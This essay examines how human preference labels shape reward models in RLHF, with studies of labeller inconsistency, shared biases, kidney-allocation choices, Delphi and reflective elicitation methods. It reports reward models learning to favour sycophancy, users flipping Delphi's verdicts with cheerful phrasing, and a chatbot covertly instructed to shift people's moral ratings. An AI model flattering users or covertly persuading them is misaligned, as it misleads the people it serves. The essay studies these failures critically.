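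*Moral Experience* describes moral empiricists as treating experience of particular situations as a source of moral knowledge. On this view, as on McGrath's, a nurse who watches a terrified patient go into surgery may come to see that her hospital's policy is wrong. But the experience gives her another moral intuition, which is feedback only if intuitions of that sort are already somewhat reliable. She can partly check this intuition by asking the patient afterwards and by describing the case to a nurse in another hospital, who has no reason to please the same surgeon.

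## What human preference labels teach a reward model

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots to give the kind of answers people prefer. The method uses judgements from people who label training data. They usually just record a judgement and go on to the next item, whereas a nurse who suspects that a patient is being wronged can ask the patient or a colleague before she acts.

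Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has stopped speaking to her sister over an unpaid loan, and asks whether she did the right thing. Output A says that she did and that she deserves better. Output B says that her anger is understandable but asks whether her sister can afford to repay the money. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes what happens next in four steps:

1. A person reads both outputs and records which one is better. This record is a preference label.
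2. If several people have labelled the same pair, the developers combine their labels, for example by majority vote.
3. The developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer and gives each output a score.
4. They train the chatbot to produce outputs that get higher scores.

The reward model lets a limited number of labels influence the chatbot's answers to requests no labeller has seen. Labellers' mistakes can spread in the same way. If people choose Output A because it is comforting, the chatbot may also learn to comfort users who ask about a risky investment. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. Coyne thinks almost all of his analysis applies to that method too.

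### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the scores, or rewards, of the two outputs. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if A scores one point more than B, and 88% if A scores two points more.

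The developers train the reward model to make the labels they collected as probable as possible. If they had many labels for one pair and a share *p* of them favoured A, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In practice, a pair often has only one or a few labels, so the reward model has to estimate the gap from similar pairs.

The formula measures how much better an output is by how often people choose it, though the two can differ. If 90% of people choose A, the gap is 2.20, even if they all think A is only slightly better.

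### Labels from AI systems and written principles

Developers can also get labels from a language model, which compares two outputs and records a preference, sometimes using written principles. Anthropic published a version of this method, called constitutional AI, in 2022. For some tasks in mathematics and programming, developers don't need preferences because they can reward outputs that pass an automatic check. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that such methods may make human labels less important. But they point out that training on preferences remains central to safety, personalisation and evaluation, and that people still decide what counts as acceptable or helpful.

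Written principles do not always have the intended effect on labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma labelled outputs using the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the reward model trained on Gemma's labels still rewarded it. Because this reward model added up ratings on named criteria, the researchers could correct it by forbidding a positive weight on sycophancy. This fix only works for biases that someone has thought to include among the criteria.

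AI labels can also differ from the preferences of the people they are meant to represent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other one 42% of the time. An AI judge and several existing reward models chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. Even when users had a clear preference, these methods predicted it correctly just under 60% of the time.

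### What a label records

A label favouring one output over another could reflect the labeller's quick reaction, their judgement after some thought, or their idea of what the developers want.

The time people take is some evidence about this. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained labellers to compare pairs of outputs from a public Anthropic dataset and explain their choices aloud afterwards. Collecting the explanations took roughly five times as long per pair as recording what labellers did on screen while judging, which suggests that people judged much faster than they could give their reasons. A quick reading may be enough to notice that Output A is one-sided, but it leaves little time to imagine the sister's side of the story. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took about seven minutes to compare long answers to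 deliberately difficult questions. Even that would not guarantee moral reflection, since labellers may spend most of the time reading.

How much a label reflects the labeller's own moral view also depends on her instructions. Coyne distinguishes three roles that labellers can have:

- **Extension.** They apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with.
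- **Evidence.** They help the designers find out something, such as whether an output is true or whether the public would find it offensive.
- **Authority.** As a representative group, they have a say in how the system should behave, even if the designers disagree with them.

A labeller who is asked which output best fits company policy applies the designers' judgement to new cases. She may think the user was right to cut off her sister but choose Output B because the policy says not to take sides in family disputes. Her label records her compliance with the policy rather than her moral intuition. Developers encourage such compliance when they write "gold" labels themselves and test labellers against them.

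Instructions and discussion can also change how often labellers agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that after the researchers improved their instructions, the share of answers on which all three labellers agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after labellers discussed their answers. Discussion may have helped people notice mistakes, but some may have gone along with a confident colleague. Coyne argues that agreement is a reasonable test of quality when labellers are applying the designers' standards or judging facts, but a poor one when they are supposed to represent a population that disagrees.

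Labellers sometimes have no preference between two outputs, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that preference datasets rarely let them say so. When He and colleagues offered a neutral option, labellers used it for 31% of helpfulness comparisons and 44% of harmlessness comparisons. Without that option, they would have had to choose one of the outputs. Random choices would do little harm, because about half would go to each output and the gap would stay near zero. But if labellers usually picked the longer answer, the reward model would learn to reward length.

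Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that many responses reflect no real preference. In one dataset, someone rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of them the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, this does not show how common such responses are.

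The study also compared each person's harmfulness ratings for requests that meant the same but used different words. In 71% of cases a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request that used different technical terms. However, the comparison covered only three pairs of requests, and the labellers rated single requests instead of choosing between outputs.

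*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measures consistency more directly. Three days after their first session, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 68% of cases, including 74% of those where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better". People are more consistent when they judge sacrificial dilemmas twice, a week apart. But ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and some may have switched only to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

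Developers could easily measure labellers' consistency more often by giving them some items twice, a quality check that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used datasets rarely contain such repetitions, so nobody can tell from them how consistent the labellers were.

### Random errors and shared errors

Inconsistent labels are not always a serious problem for a reward model. An invented example about the two outputs shows why it matters what kind of error people make:

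| What the labels reflect | Share choosing A | Reward gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences, without errors | 80% | +1.39 |
| The same preferences, with 10% of labels flipped at random | 74% | +1.05 |
| Quick reactions | 70% | +0.85 |
| Judgements the same people would make after reflection | 40% | −0.41 |

In the first two rows, 80% of people really prefer Output A. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, 72% of labels come from people who prefer A and record it correctly, and another 2% come from people who prefer B but record A by mistake, so 74% of labels favor A. The gap between the outputs' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. More labels would make this estimate more precise.

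Repeated labels would also let the developers estimate the error rate and correct for it. If every label had an independent 20% chance of being flipped, people would give the same label twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. With that much error, 68% of labels would favour A and the gap would fall to 0.75, but its sign would still be correct.

The last two rows describe a different group. Their quick reactions favour A by 70% to 30%, perhaps because it sounds kind. After thinking about the sister, 60% of them would choose B. A reward model trained on their quick reactions gives A a lead of 0.85, when B should lead by 0.41. Ten thousand more quick labels would only make the developers more certain that 70% of quick reactions favour A. Asking the same people again might not reveal the problem, since they could react the same way every time.

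This example assumes that the reward model should learn the reflective judgement. The experiments on thinking time do not show that reflection generally improves moral judgements, so developers would need a reason to think it does here. One possible reason is that quick labellers overlook the sister's interests.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two studies, both co-authored by Sinnott-Armstrong, have measured how consistently people make moral choices between two options. In the first, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) described pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, they described each patient by five features: years of life the patient would gain, number of elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, hours the patient could work afterwards, and obesity.

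In one difficult pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants and was of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependant and was overweight. But B had waited seven years, compared with A's five, and could work 30 hours a week, compared with A's ten. People chose A 63% of the time.

Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. Boerstler and colleagues analysed the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. These people departed from their usual choice no more than 1% of the time on three easy pairs, which nearly everyone decided the same way, and 12% to 14% of the time on three difficult pairs. Only five people were perfectly consistent on all six. In the smaller experiment, which had 19 participants and simpler descriptions,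 the rate was 10% for the only pair that divided people substantially.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 14% of verdicts that people reversed in the study of sacrificial dilemmas, because that study compared only two answers from each person. Someone who chooses patient A 17 times out of 20 departs from her usual choice 15% of the time, but two of her answers picked at random would differ from each other 27% of the time. Kidney choices on difficult pairs may therefore be less stable than verdicts on dilemmas.

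Close calls seem to explain the changes better than haste does. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient. People were less consistent when the two patients had similar scores. Half of the answers took no more than six seconds, but answers that took at least nine seconds were no more consistent than the rest. On the difficult pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice.

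The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which gave them more data. Limited data also accounts for much of the disagreement between models of the same person. When the researchers generated choices from a fixed rule and trained models on them in the same way, those models agreed on only 89% of pairs.

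Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the study with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart, and the patients now had eight features, including past drinking and violent crimes. People departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

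Keswani and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency makes people's choices harder to predict. They classified participants by how consistently they judged the repeated pairs and how similar the statistical models of their choices were from one session to the next. Of the 404 participants, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 in the less stable half on both. They trained a separate model on part of each person's data and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. They also trained one language model, GPT-2, on choices from all participants. Its error rate was 5 points higher for the less stable group, but it predicted every group worse than the individual models did.

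A higher error rate does not show that a model has learned the wrong preferences, because even a model that has learned a person's preferences perfectly will fail to predict some of her choices if they are partly random. The way errors changed over time is better evidence that some people began to decide differently. For the less stable group, models usually made more errors the further they had to predict beyond the session they were trained on. But participants could also have become more careless in later sessions, which would increase errors in a similar way.

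### Changes of mind and noise

Developers have to treat a change of mind differently from a random error. Suppose a participant judges the same pair in ten sessions, choosing patient A in the first four and patient B in the last six. If the developers pool her answers, B gets 60% of them and leads by 0.41. Whether this is the right result depends on why her answers changed:

- She may find the patients almost equally deserving and lean slightly towards B, in which case the order of her answers was chance. Pooling them is then appropriate, and more answers would improve the estimate.
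- She may have decided after the fourth session that she had been giving too little weight to waiting time. Her first four answers are then out of date, and B should have a much larger lead.
- She may have become tired and started looking at only one feature. Her later answers are then the worse ones, and the model should favour A.

Keswani and colleagues found that the participants whose answers were most consistent relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Existing methods can give more weight to recent choices or make training less sensitive to random errors, but developers need to know which problem they have before they can choose a method. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers may not be able to tell this from choices alone, and that they also need to learn people's reasons.

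Averaging labels can also produce a view that nobody has held. Thomson first judged that the bystander may throw the switch and later that he may not. Giving both labels equal weight would make the reward gap zero. This would represent her as indifferent, although she had argued carefully for each view.

A person's choices may also vary because she is indifferent. If she thinks two patients have equally strong claims, she may choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing her view. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients are not indifferent even if the person choosing is, so a system that helps allocate kidneys should account for her indifference instead of treating every choice as a firm preference.

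### Biases that labellers share

If many labellers make the same mistake, their errors do not cancel out. The best-known example is favouring responses that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves mathematically that if labellers tend to favour answers that affirm what the user has said, even when it is false, the reward model will learn to favour agreement. Training the chatbot to score well can then make it more sycophantic.

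*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured this tendency in five reward models, using multiple-choice questions on which a model had given the correct answer the higher score. After the study added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to that answer in 22% to 55% of cases on a general knowledge test and 25% to 87% on mathematics problems. These figures show that reward models can favour agreement even when it is clearly a mistake, but they do not show how much of the problem comes from human labels.

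Length is another source of shared bias. Longer answers sometimes contain more useful information, so preferring them is a bias only when the extra length adds nothing. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lists several methods of correcting for length. These corrections are easier to design than corrections for moral bias, because a program can count words more easily than it can tell whether an answer is unfair to someone.

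*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that shared working conditions can also push many labellers' judgements in the same direction, so checking whether labellers agree will not remove the bias. For example, labellers who all have to work quickly may prefer the output that is easier to skim. Their high agreement would then make the labels look better than they are.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in their data on harmful requests, the less consistent half of labellers gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Because inconsistency went with more permissive judgements, the researchers infer that it is not just random noise. When they removed highly inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

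Consistency does not show that the stricter verdicts are correct. Someone who rates almost every request near 100 will look consistent simply because her ratings have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent labellers would produce a better reward model.

### Moral labels and labels of helpfulness

Many labels are not about morality. A labeller comparing two explanations of photosynthesis may choose one because the other contains a factual error. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. The kidney studies support this, because people hardly ever changed their answers on easy pairs even though the question was moral.

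Labels of general helpfulness can also be unstable, as the repeated comparisons of personalised answers show. Instability may therefore depend more on how close a comparison is than on whether it is about morality. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close comparisons are also the most informative about how a person weighs different considerations. If developers left them out, the reward model would learn little about the cases in which it most needs guidance.

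The exact rates from the kidney studies probably do not carry over to RLHF. Participants chose between short lists of facts about imaginary patients, whereas labellers usually read two pieces of text and may have detailed guidelines. Most reward models also pool the judgements of many people, so independent errors partly cancel out. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the largest effect on prediction was for models of individual people.

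Random errors can still bias a reward model after labels are pooled if they are more common for some kinds of labels than for others. Suppose 80% of people prefer the more helpful of two equally harmless outputs, and 80% prefer the less harmful of two equally helpful outputs. If labellers make random errors on 10% of the first comparisons and 20% of the second, the reward gap is 1.05 for helpfulness but only 0.75 for harmlessness. When the two conflict, a reward model that adds them up will favour the more helpful but more harmful output, even though people cared about both equally.

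Shared errors are also harder to find in moral labels than in factual ones. A biologist can tell the developers that most labellers chose the wrong explanation of photosynthesis. If most labellers side with the user against her sister, the developers have no answer key to compare the labels with. They can still check whether the labellers read the conversation carefully and whether the labellers would choose differently after hearing the sister's side.

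## Attempts to base training data on considered judgements

Letting labellers hear both sides of a dispute takes time, and developers need many labels. They could instead collect a huge number of quick moral judgements and hope that a model finds the pattern behind them. The best-known attempt is Delphi, a language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. A user could type in a situation and get a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

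### Delphi and quick judgements

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an outside study of Delphi, describes the model's training data as 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from five existing datasets. The people who supplied the judgements did not have to reconcile them with each other or with a principle. Delphi still learned some fine distinctions: it labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. Human judges accepted up to 92.1% of its verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training.

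These figures measure agreement with people's judgements, so a model would score well for reproducing a prejudice that most of the judges shared. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, concedes that a model trained this way is open to the shared prejudices of crowdworkers. Agreement also reveals little about which principles a model has learned. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* points out that a utilitarian and a deontologist would both say that killing four people is worse than killing one. When the researchers gave Delphi standard moral questionnaires, its answers tended to match the moral views of the demographic groups that had supplied the labels.

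Users soon found that adding a cheerful phrase could reverse Delphi's verdicts. For example, Delphi approved of committing genocide if doing so made everybody happy. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project, arguing that a system that issues moral verdicts is telling people what to do, even if its makers only meant to describe what people think.

The Delphi team took its approach from Rawls's 1951 article, but his competent judges had to meet a stricter standard than crowdworkers do. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* notes that Rawls later wanted ethical theory to "work from both ends", with general principles guiding particular judgements, and suggests that systems like Delphi should do the same. The 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describes Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States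 and as having limited cultural awareness. It also tests a hybrid that combines Delphi with explicit moral rules. This lets principles correct judgements, but reflective equilibrium also requires revising principles in light of judgements.

### Asking one person to reconsider

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that asks people to reflect before it learns from them. In their first study, 21 participants from a Canadian university taught it what they meant by respectful behaviour in a simple computer game. Four agents share a grid of apples and litter, and each owns one quarter of it as an orchard. The participants judged one of these agents in four steps:

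1. The participant watched a few varied clips of the agent and explained in one to three sentences whether it was behaving respectfully.
2. A language model guessed which features she was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested others, such as whether the agent picked up litter.
3. She said whether the guess was right and whether the other features mattered. If she had changed her mind, she could explain the clips again.
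4. The system showed her the clip it was least certain about, and she explained that one too.

A language model then used the whole conversation to predict her verdicts on new clips. Its predictions were, on average, 68% accurate, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Without the reflective part of the conversation, accuracy was 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and accuracy was 65% with the reflective part and 53% without it.

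Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps, but the system with reflection also had more text about each person's criteria, so it could have made better predictions even if nobody's judgement had improved. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back to explain the clips again. In interviews, however, several people said the system's suggestions had changed or clarified what they meant by respect.

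The researchers measured accuracy against labels that each participant gave after the conversation. A high score therefore means that the system predicted the participant's judgements at that point, whether or not they were right. They also did not use the reward models to train an agent. In a revised version of the paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the researchers add that their participants were fairly similar to each other and that the method still needs testing on the alignment of language models.

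The study of respect also shows that pooled labels can hide differences in how people judge. Participants used 12 different features to judge the agent, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance at predicting individual verdicts. In the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, a similar network was right 77% of the time.

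Interviews can also reveal reasons that a list of choices leaves out. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules. They first said which facts about patients should matter, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. In the difficult pair described earlier, patient A would gain more years of life but patient B had waited longer, and 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A.

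Many of the participants' reasons did not fit the usual statistical model, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. Ten participants used thresholds or similar rules. One considered whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, because losing a parent would be terrible for one child or for two. A model with fixed weights would count a second dependant as much as the first. For other participants, the importance of one feature depended on another, so that dependants mattered only if they were likely to be young.

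Four participants changed their opinions as they talked. One had said that the hours a patient could work should not matter, but then realised that they might indicate quality of life after the transplant. Six participants were unsure of some judgements, and some of these six said that more information about the patients might change their minds. A label would have recorded only the final choice. The study shows what a model trained on such interviews would need to represent, but Keswani and colleagues did not train one, so the study does not show whether it would work better.

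### Collecting values from a group

Developers of a chatbot for the public also have to combine the views of people who disagree. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles with broad support. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman object that many of these principles, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", were too vague to guide a model.

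Their own method, moral graph elicitation, starts with a difficult request to a chatbot. In one example, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. A language model interviews each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its answer, and summarises the result on a "values card". One card might recommend helping the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another might recommend helping her to find people with more life experience to talk to. Participants then see pairs of cards and say which is wiser for that situation. The moral graph consists of these comparisons, and an algorithm can use it to find the values the group considers wisest.

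Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three requests chosen to be divisive. Most participants felt well represented (89.1%), and most thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest (89%). Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although the researchers had not told anyone to defer to these people. The researchers left training a model on the graph to future work.

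These results are good evidence that people found the process acceptable, but weaker evidence that it identifies wiser values, because the comparisons between cards are themselves moral intuitions. The participants also did not debate with each other, so nobody had to answer an opponent's objection.

The method also limits in advance which moral views count as values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which makes moral graphs part of a larger plan for AI systems and institutions, praises them for filtering out ideological slogans. But someone who has thought carefully about abortion may conclude that it is always wrong, and that this is a rule to follow rather than a consideration to keep in mind. A card about finding wise people to talk to would not express her view. Like Rawls's filter, this one may remove some considered judgements along with the careless ones.

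### Principles that cases can change

Developers can also reflect when they write principles for a model, as in constitutional AI. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that the training of language models already resembles wide reflective equilibrium, since both repeatedly refine messy judgements. But he thinks constitutional AI lacks an essential part of the method, because it uses principles to change the model's outputs without revising the principles in light of them. His paper is a philosophical argument and does not test whether a different procedure would produce a better model.

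The earlier example of the unpaid loan shows what is missing. Suppose labellers prefer Output A, which sides with the user, although the developers have a rule against taking sides in family disputes. The developers can use the rule to reject those labels. Now suppose another user writes that her brother hits her, and all the labellers reject an answer that stays neutral. In reflective equilibrium, the developers could change the rule in response to this case, for example by adding an exception for violence.

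Ordinary training does not do both. A reward model learns from whatever labels it receives, and constitutional AI applies whatever principles the developers provide. But developers can revise the principles between rounds of training. In 2023 Anthropic said it had added principles to make the model's responses more proportionate, after an earlier version sometimes became judgemental. Brophy's description is accurate for a single round of training but less so for the longer development process.

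In 2025, OpenAI came closer to adjusting principles and judgements in light of each other. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model outputs, then compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements and kept its own position on others. But the company decided when to revise the document, and the people who had judged the outputs did not have to reconsider their judgements.

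When Oona reflected on wealth, she had to revise her own beliefs. In AI training, by contrast, the labellers make the judgements, the developers write the principles, and the model learns from both. The developers can discard a labeller's judgement without changing her mind or learning why she made it. As a result, the documents and labels may be consistent even though nobody involved fully believes them.

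Courts have long adjusted rules and cases to each other. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who work out what a rule means by applying it to varied cases. Judges also give reasons for their decisions, which later judges can use, while preference labels usually come without reasons. But a judge can be bound by a precedent she disagrees with, unlike a person in reflective equilibrium, who is free to drop a judgement she no longer accepts. The comparison gives developers a reason to record why they resolved a hard case as they did, though Caputo's essay, like Brophy's, is an argument rather than an experiment.

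Anthropic uses Rawls's term in the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models. It hopes that Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the document's core values after careful reflection. Anthropic asks current models for feedback on the document and says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree, so the model's responses could in theory change the principles. But the constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions that Claude should keep even when an argument against them seems compelling, which makes them firmer than Rawls's provisional fixed points.

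Anthropic admits that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Brandt's objection to coherence applies here, because the same training produces both the model's values and its approval of them. The model's criticisms could be more useful, because the developers can check whether they are good.

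### What reflection costs

Reflection greatly reduces the number of judgements that developers can collect. In Blair and colleagues' study of respect, conversations took about 16 minutes on average, while labelling took about 16 seconds per clip. At those speeds, 1,000 hours of work would produce roughly 3,800 conversations or 220,000 labels. One conversation can reveal criteria that apply to many cases, so it is worth more than one label, but it would have to be worth nearly 60 to justify the time. That is more plausible when labellers share a bias than when their errors are random, because extra labels would not remove a shared bias.

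A second danger is that whoever guides the reflection may influence its result. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. They discussed other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

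| Average rating of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| No moral discussion (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. The stable average in the last row does not rule out this explanation, because it combines high and low ratings, whose shifts could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but the study is small and needs repeating. They also infer that participants did not notice the manipulation, because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something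 and still like it.

An interviewer can influence people without intending to persuade them. When Blair and colleagues' system suggested that respect might include picking up litter, it drew attention to litter and away from things it did not mention. Developers could measure this influence by giving different suggestions to randomly chosen groups. If the groups then labelled the same clips differently, the labels would partly reflect the suggestions.

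People who have to explain themselves may also invent reasons, as Haidt's model predicts. Blair and colleagues cite research on "dual-process reflective equilibrium" for the idea that reflection can help people justify, rationalise and explain their intuitions. Which of these is happening may not matter if the goal is to predict labels, but it matters a great deal if the goal is to collect considered judgements, because rationalising a prejudice only makes a person better at defending it.

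Conversely, people may have sound reactions that they cannot explain. One participant in the car study reported relying on "first instinct" or "vibes" in three or four especially hard cases. A system that learns from explanations has little to learn from in such cases. In that study, small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person predicted that person's other choices with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the system that used reflective conversations. This gap is what one would expect if the explanations left something out, but it does not prove that they did, because the networks also had more examples to learn from.

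Developers could keep a labeller's first answer as well as her later one, and examine cases where they differ. If she switches from Output A to Output B after learning that the sister has lost her job and cannot repay the loan, she has a good reason for the change. If she switches only because she found B easier to justify to an interviewer, her first answer may have been better.
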